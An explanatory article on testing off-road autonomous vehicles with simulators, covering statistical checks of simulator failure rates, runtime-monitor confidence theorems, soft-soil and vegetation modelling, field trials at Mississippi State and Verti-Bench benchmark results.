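The fault causes a failure in 1% of ditch crossings. Scenario tests are better than random driving at finding it when crossings make up less than 1% of driving, and worse when they make up more. But if crossings make up only 0.1% of driving, the fault causes just one failure in 100,000 scenarios, so finding it improves reliability very little. If they make up 10%, it causes one failure in 1,000 scenarios, so finding it helps more.

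Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. This is right, although a team that knew its vehicle often crossed ditches would not spread its tests so evenly. A team that never thought of ditches would have a worse problem, because its scenario tests would include none. Even if ditches made up only 0.1% of driving, 10,000 random scenarios would include about ten with ditches.

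### Checking a simulator against real runs

Zhao and colleagues also propose a test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. The tester estimates the rate from real scenarios and from simulated ones, then checks with 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, the "failures" are near-misses and the tolerance is two percentage points:

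| Stage | Near-misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | – |
| First simulation | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| More runs on the same simulator | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, and another 50,000 runs put its near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. The rate on real roads is less certain, because the 500 road scenarios are still consistent with anything from about 1.8% to 5%.

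The check reveals little about rare failures. If neither the road test nor the simulator produces a failure, their results match perfectly, even though the vehicle might fail once in 1,000 scenarios. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that a simulator can match the real failure rate while producing quite different failures.

A team can learn more by simulating the same courses that it drives. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots that handle objects, using pairs of real and simulated runs to correct the bias in a much larger set of simulations. For example, an off-road vehicle might fail on nine of 100 real courses but only five of the matching simulated ones. The simulator's failure rate is then four percentage points too low, so if 10,000 further simulated courses give a rate of 6%, the corrected estimate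 is 10%.

How much this helps depends on whether the simulated and real vehicles fail on the same courses. The 100 real courses alone give a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If all five simulated failures happen on courses where the real vehicle also fails, the margin falls to about four points. If only three do, the 10,000 extra runs barely reduce it, to about 5.5.

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, note that reweighting and bias correction work best when the simulator is close to reality, and that neither makes full use of easily generated simulated data when real trials are scarce. They suggest using a set of deliberately varied simulators and giving more weight to those that have predicted the real trials well. A simulator that is wrong in some respects can then be useful, but the method still needs real trials.

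### What a coarse log hides

In their August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a runtime monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, and can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As with a safety driver's takeover, it can be hard to tell whether an alarm was necessary. To find out, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, which requires detailed field logs. If they use a simulator, an error in the simulator can become an error in the field record.

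Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems about the least confidence an assessor can justify. Two apply to logs that record only that the monitor failed, and two to logs that also record how it failed. Within each pair, one theorem assumes a minimum overall failure rate, and the other assumes a minimum rate for each kind of failure.

Their illustrative assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes no more than about one error in nine billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in a weaker claim. While the monitor makes no errors, all four theorems give the same answer. Suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which is enough to reach 95%, and then one error:

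| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed to return to 95% |
|---|---|
| Only that an error occurred | about 10 billion |
| The kind of error, and a minimum rate for each kind | about 10 trillion |
| The kind of error, but only a minimum rate overall | no number is enough |

At ten decisions a second, one vehicle would need about 30 years to make 10 billion decisions and 30,000 years to make 10 trillion. Confidence never recovers in the last case because the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor makes only one kind of error. For example, if a good monitor might miss dangers but never raise false alarms, a single false alarm would show that this monitor is not good.

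The less detailed log therefore supports a stronger claim, even though the assessor's method is conservative. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of error types and using the lowest result.

They also find that when the assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent, a longer clean record first raises confidence but eventually lowers it, because a poor monitor can go a long time without an error in easy conditions.

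### Why soil, plants and mud are hard to model

A simulator can treat a paved road as a rigid surface with known grip. The road hardly changes when a vehicle drives over it, and it reflects laser pulses in a fairly simple way.

How much soil deforms depends on its moisture, the load and earlier traffic. For snow, mud and sand, Verti-Bench uses a standard approximation that divides the ground into cells and stores only each cell's current displacement. The cells move only up or down, so a wheel can press a rut into the ground but cannot push soil sideways. Verti-Bench can also simulate thousands of separate grains, but that is too slow for routine use.

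Plants are difficult to simulate because a laser beam widens as it travels, so one pulse can hit several blades of grass and the ground behind them. Carruth, Goodin and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance* that simulators built on game engines ignore this widening. The error may be negligible for a wall but large for vegetation. Their own simulator, MAVS, traces many rays for each pulse.

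*Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC* (Song, Gates and Fairley, 2025) describes how engineers at the US Army's research and development centre check each component of a simulator before the whole system. Once the model works in normal conditions, they extend it to rain, fog and dust. The order makes sense, but these are the conditions in which it is hardest to compare the simulation with reality.

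### A gravel road and a rice field

Carruth and colleagues ran a three-phase project at Mississippi State University to compare simulated and real driving. Their vehicle, a light off-road Polaris, had to follow a straight lane and avoid an obstacle in the middle.

The first phase tested perception in 3,000 simulated runs, some in rain or dust. The vehicle failed in 6.5% of all runs, but in fewer than 1% of those under ideal conditions. Errors in individual modules were poor predictors of vehicle failure, so checking a simulator's components does not guarantee that its overall failure rate is right.

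The second phase compared three planners in 32,400 runs. Two of them collided more often at low speeds. The obstacle stood exactly in the middle of the lane, so passing on the left or the right was equally good, and the planners sometimes chose a side too late. Simulation made this fault easy to find, but how often the fault occurs in use depends on how often an obstacle is so exactly centred.

In the third phase, the vehicle drove 200 times along a gravel road and failed 12 times. The matching simulations had no failures. If the true failure rates were equal, all 12 failures would occur in the real runs only about once in 4,000 such comparisons. Carruth and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the localisation system, which sometimes miscalculated the vehicle's heading at startup. MAVS did not model that fault, so more simulated runs would not have revealed it.

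The simulated speeds and paths matched the real ones fairly well on gravel, but partly because the researchers had adjusted the simulator, MAVS. At the lowest speed, the real vehicle passed the obstacle on the left in nearly every run. The researchers suspected that the GPS sensors were slightly misaligned, added the misalignment to MAVS and then got a similar pattern. They had also changed the simulated throttle to match the real engine. The match is therefore weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than correct predictions made before the real runs would have been.

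The soft-soil trials took place in a recently tilled rice field after heavy rain, where the simulated vehicle drove faster than the real one. The real vehicle left ruts 8 to 15 centimetres deep and picked up as much as 45 kilograms of mud. The model included neither effect, and its soil equations described undisturbed ground rather than tilled soil.

No real or simulated run in the rice field failed, but this is a weak test of the failure rate. The ruts kept guiding the wheels along the same path, so the 50 real runs at the lowest speed were far from independent. The field then dried out, and the team managed only four runs at higher speeds. The team also could not reproduce its rain and dust tests outdoors, so those results remain unchecked.

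### Ten systems on simulated rough ground

Verti-Bench contains 100 simulated landscapes and 1,000 navigation tasks. Xu and colleagues ran ten driving systems on every task and counted a run as a success if the vehicle came within 10 metres of its goal in under a minute. Success rates ranged from 10% to 58%. Every system failed more often by getting stuck than by rolling over.

The best systems succeeded on more than 60% of tasks on rigid ground but only about 40% on soft ground, where networks trained end to end fell below 10%. None of the systems had been trained in Verti-Bench.

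All ten systems received exact maps of the terrain and obstacles, so the results exclude failures caused by errors in perceiving the surroundings. In these tests, the robot that got stuck on a hidden log would have had the log on its map.

Xu and colleagues checked three systems on a one-tenth-scale robot, using an artificial course of rocks, foam, grass and wood:

| System | Success in Verti-Bench | Success on the physical course |
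|---|---|---|
| Planner with a learned model of the vehicle's motion (TNT) | 57% | 10 of 10 |
| Simple controller that steers along a planned route (PID) | 49% | 8 of 10 |
| Network trained by trial and error (ACL) | 37% | 5 of 10 |

The systems rank in the same order in both tests, but their success rates are quite different. This suggests that Verti-Bench is more useful for ranking systems than for predicting how often one will succeed, though it doesn't show that the simulator is wrong, because the courses were different too. Even the ranking is tentative, because with ten trials per system, chance could easily explain every gap except the one between the best and worst. The physical course had no mud, sand or snow, so it could not test the drop in success on soft ground.

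### From a simulated failure to a failure rate

In *Simulation-based acceptance testing for unmanned ground vehicles*, Sadrpour, Jin and colleagues (2013) used simulation to estimate how fast a robot could cross bumpy ground before it flipped over or damaged its suspension. They proposed using these speed limits to choose physical tests, not to replace them, much as the Defense Department now recommends.

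The same approach would work for the hidden log. A team could build the log and grass in a simulator and see whether the robot gets stuck. If it does, a single run at a real log could confirm the failure. The team could then repair the controller and test it on thousands of simulated logs of different sizes. Even if the robot crosses them all, the team still has to check the repair in real grass.

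Every later release needs a similar check. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) warns that software can stay within a safety limit in simulation and exceed it in use. It proposes a sequence of tests that limits the chance of ever deploying an unsafe release. For instance, a team could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving the first release, then halve that allowance for each new release, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

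Even with a perfect simulator, the team could not predict how often the robot will get stuck in use, because that depends on how many logs lie in the grass where it works, how large they are and how often its routes cross them. The team needs a survey or field driving to find out.
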